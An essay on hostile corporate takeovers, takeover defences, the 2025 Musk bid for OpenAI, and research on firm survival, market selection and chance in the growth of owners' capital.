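A bidder often starts by buying a small stake and making the board a private offer. If the directors refuse, the bidder can publish the offer to put pressure on them, a tactic called a *bear hug*. It can also make a *tender offer* directly to the shareholders, or start a *proxy fight* by asking them to elect new directors. The media company Paramount Skydance tried both, and also went to court, to win Warner Bros. Discovery, which had agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix for $82.7 billion. Warner's board eventually preferred Paramount's offer of $110 billion for the whole company, according to Kirman, Goldfeld and Tetelbaum (2026) in *Current Developments in Takeover Law and Practice*. Many hostile bids end this way, with the board agreeing to a deal once the price is high enough.

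Takeover defences date back at least to the railway era. *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2014) retells a partly legendary story from 1868, when Cornelius Vanderbilt was secretly buying up the Erie Railroad. Its managers kept printing new shares for him to buy, and he lost more than $1 million without gaining control. A *poison pill* works in a similar way. If anyone's stake passes a set limit, the other shareholders may buy new shares cheaply, which reduces the bidder's percentage of the company. In 2025, the Japanese machine-tool maker Makino used a pill against its rival Nidec, which withdrew its bid after failing to block the pill in court.

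A pill blocks a hostile tender offer but can't stop anyone from making an offer to the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses*. Directors can cancel a pill, so a determined bidder tries to replace them. With a *staggered board*, only about a third of the directors stand for election each year, so the bidder has to win at two annual meetings. If the founders' shares carry most of the votes, or one shareholder owns a majority, the bidder can't win without their consent.

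According to a Cato Institute article, Britain prohibits managers from using defensive tactics against takeovers, while Delaware gives them a good deal of freedom. Where the law permits these tactics, they protect a rainforest programme and an idle management equally well.

### A rare event, but perhaps an effective threat

Successful hostile takeovers have become rare. Cain and colleagues' 2014 draft follows American listed firms from 1965 to 2013, excluding banks, railways, airlines and utilities. Hostile bids made up 40% of completed takeovers in 1967. Their share peaked again at 29% in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, but has averaged less than 5% since then. The chance that a hostile bidder would take over a given firm was highest in 1973, at 0.52%, and was 0.23% in 1987. Since 1995 it has stayed at or below about 0.1%. At that annual rate, a firm would have a 5% chance of being taken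 over by a hostile bidder within fifty years, compared with 23% at the 1973 rate.

More recent counts look higher because they include bids that failed or later became friendly. Hostile and unsolicited deals made up about 11% of global takeover activity in 2024 and 7.5% in 2025, according to Kirman and colleagues. Paul, Weiss puts them at 14.2% of bids for American listed companies worth at least $100 million in the year to July 2026. In Britain, the law firm White & Case (2026) counted four hostile offers and 12 bear hugs between January and August. White & Case's *The year of the bear hug* covers eleven public approaches, including three hostile bids, none of which had yet led to a completed takeover. Where the board eventually agreed, the bidder had raised its price by a median of 18.5%.

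It isn't clear that legal defences caused the decline. *Do takeover laws matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2017) found that laws approving poison pills had no discernible effect on hostile takeovers, but that laws making bidders pay a fair price reduced them. In the paper's 2014 draft, the poison pill laws were followed by more successful hostile takeovers, perhaps because bidders then knew exactly what they had to overcome.

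The threat of a takeover can change how managers behave even if nobody carries it out. Cain and colleagues' draft cites research by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan on state laws that make a bidder wait several years before merging with a company that resists. After states passed these laws, wages rose and firms invested less in new plants. This suggests that fear of takeovers had been holding wages down, which fits Manne's argument. But the 2017 paper found that these laws, too, had no discernible effect on hostile takeovers, so managers may have relaxed because they overestimated how much the laws protected them.

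Researchers also disagree about whether the threat of takeover makes companies better run. Cain and colleagues found that companies with stronger protection against takeovers had lower value, as one would expect if secure managers become complacent. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews the evidence and concludes that the market for corporate control brings no meaningful benefits.

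### What buyers change

Manne's theory fits the companies that hostile bidders choose. In *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) cite earlier work showing that investors valued the targets' assets less highly than those of other firms in the same industry. But a low price could also mean that investors had misjudged a well-run company.

Bhagat and colleagues examined all 62 American hostile contests between 1984 and 1986 with a price of at least $50 million. Bidders or rival buyers acquired 50 of the companies. Corporate raiders such as Carl Icahn and T. Boone Pickens mattered less in the long run than their fame suggests. Two or three years later, raiders, investment firms and teams of former managers controlled only 20% of the assets that had changed hands, while corporations that already owned similar assets held 72%. Many raiders were in effect middlemen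 who bought sprawling companies and sold their divisions to specialists. One would therefore have to look at the specialists to find out whose goals replaced the old ones.

Large cuts in investment were uncommon. Layoffs hit well-paid office staff hardest, and the savings explained perhaps 10 to 20% of the average premium. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers relied on company reports and the press, which don't mention every layoff. They tracked jobs, taxes and assets rather than the companies' stated goals, so if a company closed its head office and abandoned a charitable aim, the figures would show only a saving.

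### Are the gains from broken promises?

Shleifer and Summers argue that a large part of the gain from hostile takeovers comes from breaking promises. Many of a company's most useful agreements are unwritten. For example, a young engineer may accept low pay because she expects a secure and well-paid job at fifty. The company could save money by firing her at that age, so she needs to trust that it won't. Shareholders therefore benefit from appointing managers who would keep such promises even at the shareholders' expense. These might be people who have spent thirty years in the company, or heirs brought up to believe in looking after the staff.

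Later, when the promises to workers have become expensive, shareholders would profit from breaking them. The current managers won't do this, but a hostile bidder can replace them with managers who will. Part of the takeover premium is then money that the workers had expected to receive. The company's value to its owners rises, but this doesn't prove that it has become more productive.

The paper's main example is Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in 1985. He paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million over the shares' earlier value. Pilots and machinists accepted pay cuts, and cheaper recruits replaced many of the flight attendants. Shleifer and Summers put the savings at $200 million a year or more. Because the airline was so risky, they value all the future savings at only $800 million. Subtracting the shares and profit share that workers received in return leaves a transfer of about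 $600 million from workers to owners, roughly one and a half times the premium.

TWA doesn't quite fit the theory, as Shleifer and Summers admit. Its managers seem to have resisted Icahn to save their own jobs rather than out of loyalty to the staff, whose wages they had also wanted to cut. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Bengt Holmström calls one airline weak evidence and adds that workers can also gain if a takeover rescues a failing company.

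Larger samples suggest that broken promises usually account for much less of the gain. Joshua Rosett's *Do Union Wealth Concessions Explain Takeover Premiums?* found no statistically significant change in the growth of union wages after takeovers. According to Bhagat and colleagues, Rosett's estimates imply that union concessions could explain at most 9% of the premium, or 21% where the chief executive also changed. Some buyers took surplus money out of pension funds, which was worth about 13% of the premium in those cases, but only a tenth of takeovers involved it. Shleifer worked with Bhagat on this later, more modest assessment.

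Workers still have some reason to worry about takeovers. *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?* (Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark, 1995) found little sign that bidders chose companies because they paid more than the market rate. After the takeovers, however, it found fewer senior workers, and where the workforce was relatively senior, pay rose less with length of service. Workers as a whole did not seem to get a smaller share of what the company earned. So the losses fell on long-serving staff, who were the most likely to have been relying on a promise, even if breaking it was rarely the purpose of the bid.

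If obedient AIs managed the company, a buyer would not have to replace any managers, because the AIs would keep a promise only as long as their owner wanted them to. The engineer would need a written contract, or an AI whose developers had given it some scruples of its own about breaking promises.

### Selling the company and keeping the goal

A takeover gives the buyer control of a company, but it need not shift wealth towards the buyer. Suppose the bidder for the rainforest-loving paper company began with $1 billion in cash. After the purchase she has $100 million in cash and a company worth $1 billion, so her capital has grown by 10%. The sellers had $700 million in shares and now have $900 million, a rise of 29%. If the buyer and sellers have different goals, the capital behind the sellers' goals has grown faster.

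Evidence from the 1980s supports the same conclusion. Bhagat and colleagues report that target companies' shareholders made large gains while bidders roughly broke even, and that companies making tender offers lost a little on average. Many overpaid because their managers wanted to run a larger company. Buying companies eagerly is therefore an effective way to gain control of particular companies but a poor way to gain a larger share of the world's capital.

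In the example, the rainforest loses its $30 million a year unless the sellers replace the money. Suppose they care about the rainforest as much as the managers did. They used to receive $70 million a year in profit. If they invest their $900 million at 10%, they receive $90 million a year, so they can keep $70 million and give the rainforest $20 million. The old goal is still funded, but with a third less money. At $11 a share, they would receive $110 million a year and could give $40 million. So the old goal gets more money than before if the price exceeds what the company would be worth when run purely for profit. A bidder would pay that much only if it expected a further gain, for example from combining the company with its own.

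A sole owner can hold out for such a price, but someone with a hundred shares can't, because the bid will probably succeed or fail whatever she does. If she refuses and the others sell, she keeps her shares in a company that no longer protects any rainforest. So each shareholder may decide to sell, even if all of them care about the programme.

Most shareholders of a large company probably don't share its aim. A church, a university and a retired dentist may each own a small part of the same thousand companies through a fund. They want the money for different things and may agree only that they want more of it. Their votes and their willingness to sell to the highest bidder push each company towards profit, but don't make the shareholders themselves any more devoted to growth. Takeovers could therefore make companies' strategies more alike while leaving their owners' ultimate goals as varied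 as before.

An investor who owns equal stakes in the bidder and the target doesn't care about the takeover premium, since she pays it to herself. She profits only if the two companies together become more valuable. Because her return depends on all her holdings, if an accident at an AI company would damage the rest of her portfolio, she might want that company to be more careful than its own profits would justify.

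An owner who sells a company can still spend the proceeds on a goal such as protecting rainforest. But if the goal is for that particular company to behave a certain way, selling it means giving up the goal, whatever the price. OpenAI's directors faced roughly this choice in 2025.

### The bid for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI* (Clark and Metz, 2025) describes it as a bid for the nonprofit that controlled the company, while *Musk’s $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short* (Capacity Media, 2025) describes it as a bid for all of the company's assets. Musk's lawyer said the group would raise its offer and match any other.

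The bidders said they wanted to return OpenAI to its original charitable mission, according to Newser's *OpenAI Board Rejects Bid by Musk-Led Group* (2025). But Musk already owned a competitor, xAI, and Semafor's *OpenAI board rejects Elon Musk’s takeover bid* (2025) notes that xAI was run for profit.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the offer down the same day and jokingly offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. The board unanimously rejected Musk's offer on 14 February, according to Ghaffary and Metz's *‘OpenAI is not for sale’* (2025). OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the proposal was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission, and the company's chair, Bret Taylor, called it an attempt to disrupt a competitor. The company added that any future bid would be disingenuous, according to Reuters' *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer* (2025).

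Manne's mechanism couldn't work here because a nonprofit has no shareholders who could accept a tender offer from Musk or elect other directors. The board was free to refuse any price, and it could give a reason that an ordinary company's board would struggle to defend. The $97.4 billion could have made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, but it would have had to pursue its mission without controlling one of the companies most likely to build artificial general intelligence.

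Both sides claimed to be defending the same founding purpose, so their statements are weak evidence of what either would have done with OpenAI. Directors who only wanted to keep their positions would have sent much the same letter, and a competitor who wanted to slow the company down would have made much the same offer.

The bid may still have affected OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Charities generally have to receive fair value for what they give up, and a public offer of $97.4 billion would have made a much lower valuation hard to justify. But OpenAI dropped the plan after talks with two attorneys general, so it is hard to tell how much Musk contributed.

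### Buying AI companies without consent

Control of the leading AI developers is hard to buy without the consent of those who hold it. OpenAI's foundation can remove the company's directors, Anthropic's founders and trust hold special voting shares, and Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta. The developers' size also makes them expensive to take over. The value of the foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in late 2025, more than four times what Paramount offered for Warner in one of the largest takeover battles ever.

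Smaller AI companies are often privately owned, so a bidder can't buy their shares on a stock exchange. In August 2026 the rocket and AI company SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion. Five days later it reportedly tried to buy Cursor's competitor Cognition. Cognition's chief executive said the company was not for sale and denied that any talks had taken place (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition*).

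Ordinary shareholders have more say over some of the companies that supply computing power. In 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy the data-centre company Core Scientific for $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. Activist investors urged Core Scientific's shareholders to reject the deal (Goldfeld, Roth and Stagliano, 2025, in *Mergers and Acquisitions*). Even if such investors have no view about AI, they can make it harder for an AI company to buy computing power, or they can push a supplier into a sale its managers didn't want.

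Governments can gain some control over a company without bidding for it. Kirman and colleagues describe how the American government approved the Japanese purchase of U.S. Steel only after receiving a "golden share", which gives it certain rights over how the company is run. It has also taken a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel. A government that considered an AI company vital to national security could demand something similar, and founders' extra votes would do little to stop a state that could block their deals or change the law.

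A rival can also hire a company's staff instead of buying the company. Large technology companies have absorbed AI start-ups through such deals, known as *acquihires*, and Kirman and colleagues report that American regulators began to examine them more closely in early 2026. OpenAI's staff showed how powerful this route could be when they threatened to leave in 2023. Hiring a company's staff could become less effective as AI does more of the work, because employees who leave can't lawfully take the models and computers with them. Whoever controlled a company run mainly by obedient AIs would then have less to fear from both staff and bidders, whatever the company's goal.

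## How strongly do markets weed out firms?

A company that no rival can buy may still run out of customers or money. Economists often assume that competition eliminates badly run firms. Fontanelli (2023) writes in *Theories of market selection* that most models ignore irrational firms on the assumption that only rational ones would survive, an argument that goes back to Milton Friedman in 1953. In these models, a rational firm maximises its profit. If markets selected this strictly, an owner who ran a company for any other purpose would soon lose it.

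### How long listed companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies*. Their database held 28,853 companies, of which 26,561 reported sales at some point. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database, which could be long after its founding, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

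About half of the companies disappeared within ten years. The risk of disappearing in any given year was roughly the same at every age, and this held in every broad sector. Counting only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period gives a half-life of seven years, which is too low because it leaves out the longest-lived companies. Methods that include the 6,868 companies already listed in 1950 or still listed in 2009 give 10.5 to 12 years. The longest estimate corresponds to a yearly risk of just under 6%.

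Almost no company dies in the database's first twenty years, probably because its early records leave out many companies that had failed. When Daepp and colleagues used only the years from 1975 on, their half-life estimates changed by less than two years.

| Why companies disappeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
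| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken private | 2.8% |
| Leveraged buyout, reverse acquisition or new reporting format | 1.2% |

Bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8% of the disappearances. If the yearly risk of disappearing is 6%, about one listed company in 200 goes bankrupt or is liquidated each year. The number of failures is probably higher, since some of the companies under "other" and "no longer listed" may have failed, and some struggling companies are bought before they fail. But even if every company in those two categories had failed, nearly half of the disappearances would be mergers and similar deals.

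After a merger, a company's staff, factories and routines may carry on inside another company. Daepp and colleagues suggest that companies combine when it becomes cheaper to do certain work in-house, and split when it becomes cheaper to buy that work from another company. If so, a merger need not mean that either company was doing badly. Turnover is therefore a poor measure of failure, because it counts healthy companies that were bought as well as companies that went bankrupt.

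Even a real closure may not mean that a firm was badly run. In *Firm Exit and Financial Frictions*, Bornstein and Castillo-Martinez (2026) used confidential US census data to fit a model of firms that cannot always borrow what they need. In the model, removing the obstacles to finance cuts the share of firms that close each year from 9.3% to 5.0%, so a shortage of finance causes nearly half of closures. A rich owner can often cover such a shortage, so markets may be weeding out firms whose owners lack money as well as firms that are badly managed.

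### The same risk at every age

Researchers have proposed that young firms may be fragile because they lack experience and regular customers, while old firms may become rigid or may have specialised in something people no longer want. The management researchers Anne Marie Knott and Hart Posen treat a high death rate among young firms as evidence of market selection.

Suppose that half of all firms have a 12% chance of failing each year, and the other half a 2% chance. The average risk starts at 7% and falls to about 3% after twenty years, because most of the weak firms have gone. If markets were sorting firms by lasting differences this large, older firms should be noticeably safer. Daepp and colleagues found no such decline in risk, although there are hints in their data that more companies reach a very great age than a constant risk would allow. At a risk of 10% a year, practically no company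 would last two centuries, yet several in Japan and Europe have, including the Japanese temple builder Kongo Gumi, which lasted from 578 to 2006.

But a constant risk doesn't rule out selection either. Firms could become more rigid with age, which would offset the gradual removal of the weak. Or markets could close the worst 6% of firms every year, while firms' performance changed so much from year to year that the survivors were no more likely than anyone else to do well the next year. Selection would then be severe every year but have little lasting effect. Closing 6% of firms at random would produce the same constant risk.

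Listed companies are also unusual. By the time they list, many have already survived their most dangerous years, and selling shares to the public gives them cash. This may explain why fewer of them disappear in their first few years on the market than would if the risk were the same every year. Companies that were larger when they entered the database also tended to last longer.

Lifespans also don't capture most of competition's effects on surviving firms. A company's market share can fall from 50% to 1% without the company going out of business.

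### Do productive firms gain ground?

To look for selection among surviving firms, economists usually divide an industry's productivity growth into improvements within firms and shifts between them, using close relatives of the Price equation. Let $\pi_i$ be the productivity of firm *i*, meaning the value it adds per employee, and $s_i$ its share of the industry's employees. A bar stands for the average of two successive years. The change in the industry's productivity is then

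$$\Delta\Pi = \underbrace{\sum_i \bar s_i\,\Delta\pi_i}_{\text{within firms}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \bar\pi_i\,\Delta s_i}_{\text{between firms}} .$$

Economists commonly treat the between-firm term as the effect of selection.

Suppose an industry has two shipyards, each with half of the workers. The first produces $100,000 per worker and the second $80,000. A year later, the first produces $120,000 per worker and employs 60% of the workers, while the second still produces $80,000 per worker. The industry's average output per worker has risen by $14,000. The first shipyard's improvement accounts for $11,000 of this, and the shift of workers to it accounts for $3,000.

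Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied this formula to 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007 (from 2001 in Germany). In the median industry, movement between firms contributed 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. Selection was no stronger in the United Kingdom and the United States, which have a reputation for freer markets. It also wasn't consistently stronger in the same industries across countries. In textiles, movement between firms contributed 57% of productivity growth in France, but its contribution was negative in the other three countries.

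Productivity varied enough between firms for market selection to have a large effect. In the United Kingdom, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity was more than three times as productive as one a standard deviation below. But the more productive firms mostly did not grow by taking business from the others.

The researchers then tested directly whether productive firms' sales grew faster. Productivity explained 14% to 19% of the variation in growth rates in the median industry of each country, and nearly all of this came from recent changes in productivity. Firms that had just become more productive tended to grow, while those that had been well ahead of their competitors for years grew hardly any faster than others. Even these estimates may be too high, because things the study could not measure, such as research spending, probably raise both productivity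 and growth.

*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of French and Italian manufacturers, put the figure at only 3% to 5%. Part of the difference arises because the earlier method compared each firm with itself in other years. If a firm was always productive and always grew quickly, the method attributed its growth to unexplained characteristics of the firm instead of its productivity. The later method corrects this and also includes the previous year's productivity.

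Bottazzi and colleagues found that productive firms had one lasting advantage, higher profits, but didn't turn those profits into faster growth.

The link may look so weak partly because the firms in an industry don't all compete with each other. Dosi and colleagues give the example of carmakers. Hardly anyone chooses between a small Fiat and a Ferrari, so a difference in productivity between their makers should have little effect on their sales. If Fiat becomes more productive, however, it may win customers from other makers of small cars. This would explain why changes in a firm's productivity predict its growth better than its productivity level does, though testing the explanation would take data on individual products.

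### Why some studies find stronger selection

Most studies measure productivity by revenue because they lack data on each firm's prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries with data on both prices and quantities. Suppose one cement works makes 100 tonnes per worker and sells them at $90 a tonne, while another makes 90 tonnes per worker and sells them at $100. Both earn $9,000 per worker, so they look equally productive, but the first is more efficient and the second has customers willing to pay more. Each advantage helps a firm survive, and the study concludes that earlier work understated the effects of both because revenue figures combine them. New producers also charged less than established ones, so earlier work had understated what entry contributed to productivity.

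The four-country estimates leave out new firms and closures. Dosi and colleagues could study only firms present in successive years, because a firm that vanished from the data might have closed or stopped filing accounts. This could hide a lot of selection, since about half of new firms close within five years. Retailing also seems to depend more on entry, exit and movement between firms than manufacturing does, according to research reviewed in *Growth and survival of the ‘fitter’?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017).

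That paper followed American firms founded in 2004 through their first years. The more productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of which firms closed, and profitability had no significant effect. In older data on American factories, many unproductive ones stayed open. About half of the factories that closed came from the two least productive groups, but nearly 30% came from the two most productive.

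Some of the disagreement comes from different ways of dividing up the same change. In the shipyard example, $2,000 of the $14,000 arises because the first shipyard grew and improved at the same time. The formula above divides this equally between the two terms. Price's equation assigns all of it to transmission, which leaves selection with $2,000, or 14% of the total. Assigning all of it to selection would give selection $4,000, or 29%. The length of the period also affects the result, as it did in Holm's Danish figures.

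The strength of selection may also change over time. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that American businesses' employment had become less responsive to their productivity. In a 2018 version of the paper, the response of young high-tech firms after 2000 was half to two thirds of its 1990s peak. In Canadian manufacturing, however, Bérubé, Dostie and Vilhuber found in *Estimation of the contribution of labour reallocation to productivity growth in Canada* that the movement of workers between firms and the entry of new firms contributed much more to productivity growth after 2000 than in the 1990s, though improvement within firms still accounted for the larger part.

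In a newer study based on corporate tax records, *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found that firms' fixed assets grew fastest at intermediate levels of productivity and slowly at both extremes. A 1% wider spread of productivity within an industry was associated with growth about 0.06 percentage points lower. If markets simply rewarded productivity, the most productive firms would grow fastest, and a wider spread would strengthen selection.

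### What AI has changed so far

Research on AI and firm turnover has mostly covered new firms. In *AI as “Co-founder”*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared small areas of China by how much AI expertise they had before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the number of new firms rose sharply in areas with more expertise, and the increase amounted to 6.0% of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, while fewer large firms entered.

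The American pattern is similar but less certain. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, found that applications to start a business grew faster in industries where AI can do more of the work. Between October 2022 and March 2026, they rose by 46% in professional services and 7% in construction. But they rose by only 7% in finance, the most exposed industry, and Gallacher could not rule out other causes. Total applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell, so many of the new ventures may be one person working with software.

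AI also seems to help some young firms grow. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that American start-ups whose tasks were more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, but became more productive and expanded faster. Venture capitalists made smaller, more frequent investments, which helped more firms get started.

Most established firms had noticed little effect from AI by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These answers mostly concern much weaker systems than today's. Younger and more productive firms used AI more, so AI could eventually widen the gaps between firms.

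None of these studies shows whether AI has made firms more likely to fail. More new firms could still change the mix of owners' goals in the market, because founders with unusual goals who could never have afforded a staff may now start firms. How much capital ends up serving those goals depends on how the firms do after they start.

### Selection on firms and selection on owners

The research on productivity doesn't measure selection on goals. The four owners in the earlier example all earn the same return and grow at different rates only because their goals differ, so a study that recorded only productivity would find no selection among them.

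Markets could also be very effective at removing unproductive firms without changing the mix of owners' goals. This would happen if people with different goals were equally good at running firms.

Goals might explain some of the differences in growth that productivity doesn't. In the four-country study, lasting, unmeasured differences between firms explained more of the variation in growth than productivity did. Dosi and colleagues think these could include how much growth a firm is content with, as well as its finances and culture. But half of the firms appear in the data for fewer than six years, so a run of lucky years can look like a lasting difference.

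Owners with a particular goal could also end up with most of the capital even if that goal explained very little of the yearly variation in growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that owners fall into two equal groups and that one group's capital grows by two percentage points a year more than the other's. If individual owners' growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the groups explains only about 0.25% of the variation in any year. After a century, the faster group has about seven times as much capital as the slower one, provided that each group is large enough for luck to average out. The low percentages in studies of productivity are therefore weaker evidence against selection than they look. The better evidence is that firms with persistently high productivity hardly grew faster than others, which leaves little difference to accumulate.

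An owner's goals can also keep a firm alive despite poor results. Research that Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri review found that owners close their firms when performance falls below a personal threshold, which depends on what else they could do and how much they enjoy the work. A potter who loves her workshop may run it for decades on an income that would make a more business-minded owner quit, even though her capital grows slowly or not at all. Friedman's argument implies that firms like hers would disappear.

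Firms and their owners can also fare differently. Shareholders who sell in a takeover keep their capital, as the paper company's shareholders did. An efficient firm that never expands may be making its owner rich through dividends, even though its sales show no sign of selection.

Someone who owned equal stakes in 100 listed companies would lose about one of them to bankruptcy or liquidation every two years. Even if those stakes became worthless, the owner would lose an average of less than 0.5% of their capital a year. If every company under "other" and "no longer listed" had also become worthless, the loss would be about 3% a year. The charitable foundation in the earlier example gives away 10% of its capital each year, so its goal slows its growth far more than firm failures would.

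A founder whose whole fortune is in one AI company is much more exposed. If that company goes bankrupt, the founder loses almost all the capital behind their goal at once, however strongly that goal favoured growth.

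## When does chance outweigh selection among a few owners?

Drift, or change due to chance, matters more in small populations, because a single bankruptcy can end a goal that only one founder holds but removes very little of the capital behind a goal that a thousand founders share.

Suppose there are four equally rich owners, two devoted to growth and two to comfort. Each has a 10% chance of losing everything in the next decade, for reasons unrelated to their goals. The balance between the goals has a 31% chance of changing, because if just one owner failed, the even split would become one third against two thirds. If there were 2,000 such owners, split evenly, about 200 would fail, but each goal's share would almost certainly stay between 49% and 51%.

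Drift doesn't favour any goal, but it does reduce variety. A goal that loses its last holder is gone unless someone new adopts it.

### How often an advantage wins

Biologists often study drift with Patrick Moran's 1958 model. *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo, 2015) describes it for a population of *N* members. One member starts as a variant with relative fitness *r*, meaning it is *r* times as likely to reproduce as any other member. At each step, one member reproduces and its copy replaces a member picked at random. Eventually, either every member is a copy of the variant or the variant has died out.

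The number of variants changes only when a variant replaces an ordinary member or an ordinary member replaces a variant. However many variants there are, the first event is *r* times as likely as the second. If *r* is 1.1, about 52% of the changes are increases. The chance that a single variant eventually takes over is

$$\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^N},$$

or $1/N$ if it has no advantage. If *i* members have the variant at the start, the top of the fraction becomes $1-1/r^i$.

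| Members with the variant at the start | Chance of taking over if *r* = 1.1 | Chance with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 24% | 20% |
| 2 of 5 | 46% | 40% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 61% | 1% |
| 400 of 1,000 | almost 100% | 40% |

Among five owners, a 10% advantage in reproduction hardly changes a variant's odds of taking over. Even a variant that reproduces twice as fast as the others takes over only 52% of the time if it starts with one owner. Among 1,000 owners, a 10% advantage makes a variant that starts with one owner 91 times as likely to take over as it would be without the advantage. It still fails ten times out of eleven, because it can die out before it spreads to many owners. Once 400 owners have it, it is practically certain to take over.

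Most of the Moran model's assumptions don't hold for owners. Owners differ greatly in size, while the model counts every member of the population equally. They can all grow at once and need never die or be replaced, whereas a member in the model can gain only by replacing another. The model also assumes perfect copying, and most heirs are not perfect copies of the owners they succeed.

The model also lets any member replace any other, whereas Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues look at populations in which members can replace only certain others. In a large star-shaped population, where every other member is linked only to a central one, an advantage of *r* has the effect of *r*². A variant with an *r* of 1.1 then takes over about 17% of the time instead of 9%. In another of their cases, two members can each replace a third but nobody can replace them, so no single variant can ever take over. Some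 leading AI developers are in a similar position, because special voting shares protect them from hostile bidders. Moran's formula is therefore useful for showing the effect of small numbers, but not for forecasting which owner will win.

### When capital compounds

A more suitable model lets each owner's capital grow or shrink by a random percentage every year. These changes multiply, so a loss outweighs a gain of the same percentage. In an example from *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a firm that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next ends up 25% smaller than it began. Using the logarithm of growth avoids this problem, because the logarithms of successive gains and losses can be added.

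Suppose one owner's yearly log growth is higher than another's by *d* on average. Each owner's log growth also varies from year to year with a standard deviation of *s*, independently of the other's. After *t* years, the average gap between the logarithms of their capital has grown by $dt$. Each owner's luck adds $s^2$ to the variance of the gap every year, so the standard deviation of the gap is $s\sqrt{2t}$. The two are equal when

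$$dt = s\sqrt{2t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{2s^2}{d^2}.$$

If the owners started with equal capital, the one with faster average growth then has an 84% chance of being ahead. With an *s* of 20%, reaching that point takes 800 years if *d* is 1% but only 8 years if *d* is 10%. After a century with a 1% difference, the faster owner has only a 64% chance of being ahead. Even if two owners had identical prospects, the richer one would typically have almost seven times as much as the other after a century.

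The waiting times depend heavily on how volatile the owners' capital is. If each owner's whole fortune were in a single company and *s* were 40%, they would be 3,200 and 32 years. If both owners were widely diversified endowments with an *s* of 10%, they would be 200 and 2 years.

In the earlier example of four owners, the growth-minded owner's wealth grows 20% a year and the other three owners' grows 10%, a difference in log growth of about 8.7%. With an *s* of 20%, the growth-minded owner would be the richest of the four after thirty years in about 89% of cases. Chance therefore outweighs the effect of a goal that lowers its owner's growth by a percentage point, but the effect of a goal that halves its owner's return would usually show within a generation.

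Owners of AI would share much of their luck, since a chip shortage or a recession would hit them all. Shared shocks don't change who is ahead. If the correlation between the two owners' yearly shocks is ρ, the waiting time is multiplied by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.8 shortens a wait of 800 years to 160 years, and a wait of 8 years to 1.6 years.

Faster growth doesn't necessarily strengthen selection. If AI raised every owner's growth rate by the same amount, *d* and the waiting time would stay the same. If it sped up the whole economy tenfold, so that a year brought as many gains and losses as a decade does now, the wait would fall from 800 years to 80. If *d* rose tenfold while yearly volatility stayed at 20%, the wait would fall from 800 years to 8.

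A large head start can keep a slower-growing owner ahead for a long time. If *d* is 10%, a faster-growing owner who starts with a tenth of the other's capital has an even chance of being ahead after 23 years and an 84% chance after 41 years. If *d* is 1%, reaching those chances takes about 230 and 1,200 years.

Having more owners doesn't make any one owner's fate more predictable. Suppose 100 owners start with equal capital, *s* is 20%, and one growth-minded owner has a two-point advantage over the rest. After fifty years, this owner has about a 5% chance of being the richest, compared with 1% for an owner with no advantage. The total capital behind a goal is more predictable if many owners share that goal, because their good and bad luck partly cancel out.

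How well luck cancels depends on how evenly the capital is spread. *Compositional Growth Models* (2024) uses an *effective number* for the units that make up a firm, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. The same measure works for owners. Five equal owners have an effective number of 5, but if one holds 80% and the others 5% each, the number is only about 1.5. Luck also lowers the effective number over time. If 1,000 owners start out equal and each has an *s* of 20%, their effective number falls to roughly 400 after 25 years.

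### Luck in real firms

Research suggests that chance plays a large part in firms' growth. Paul Geroski's survey, *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice*, concludes that most studies' results fit a *random walk*, in which each period's growth is unpredictable and adds to what came before. According to *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, average growth rates don't depend on a firm's size, and systematic factors explain little of the variation between firms. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* calls this a puzzle because lasting differences in firms' abilities apparently aren't reflected in their growth rates.

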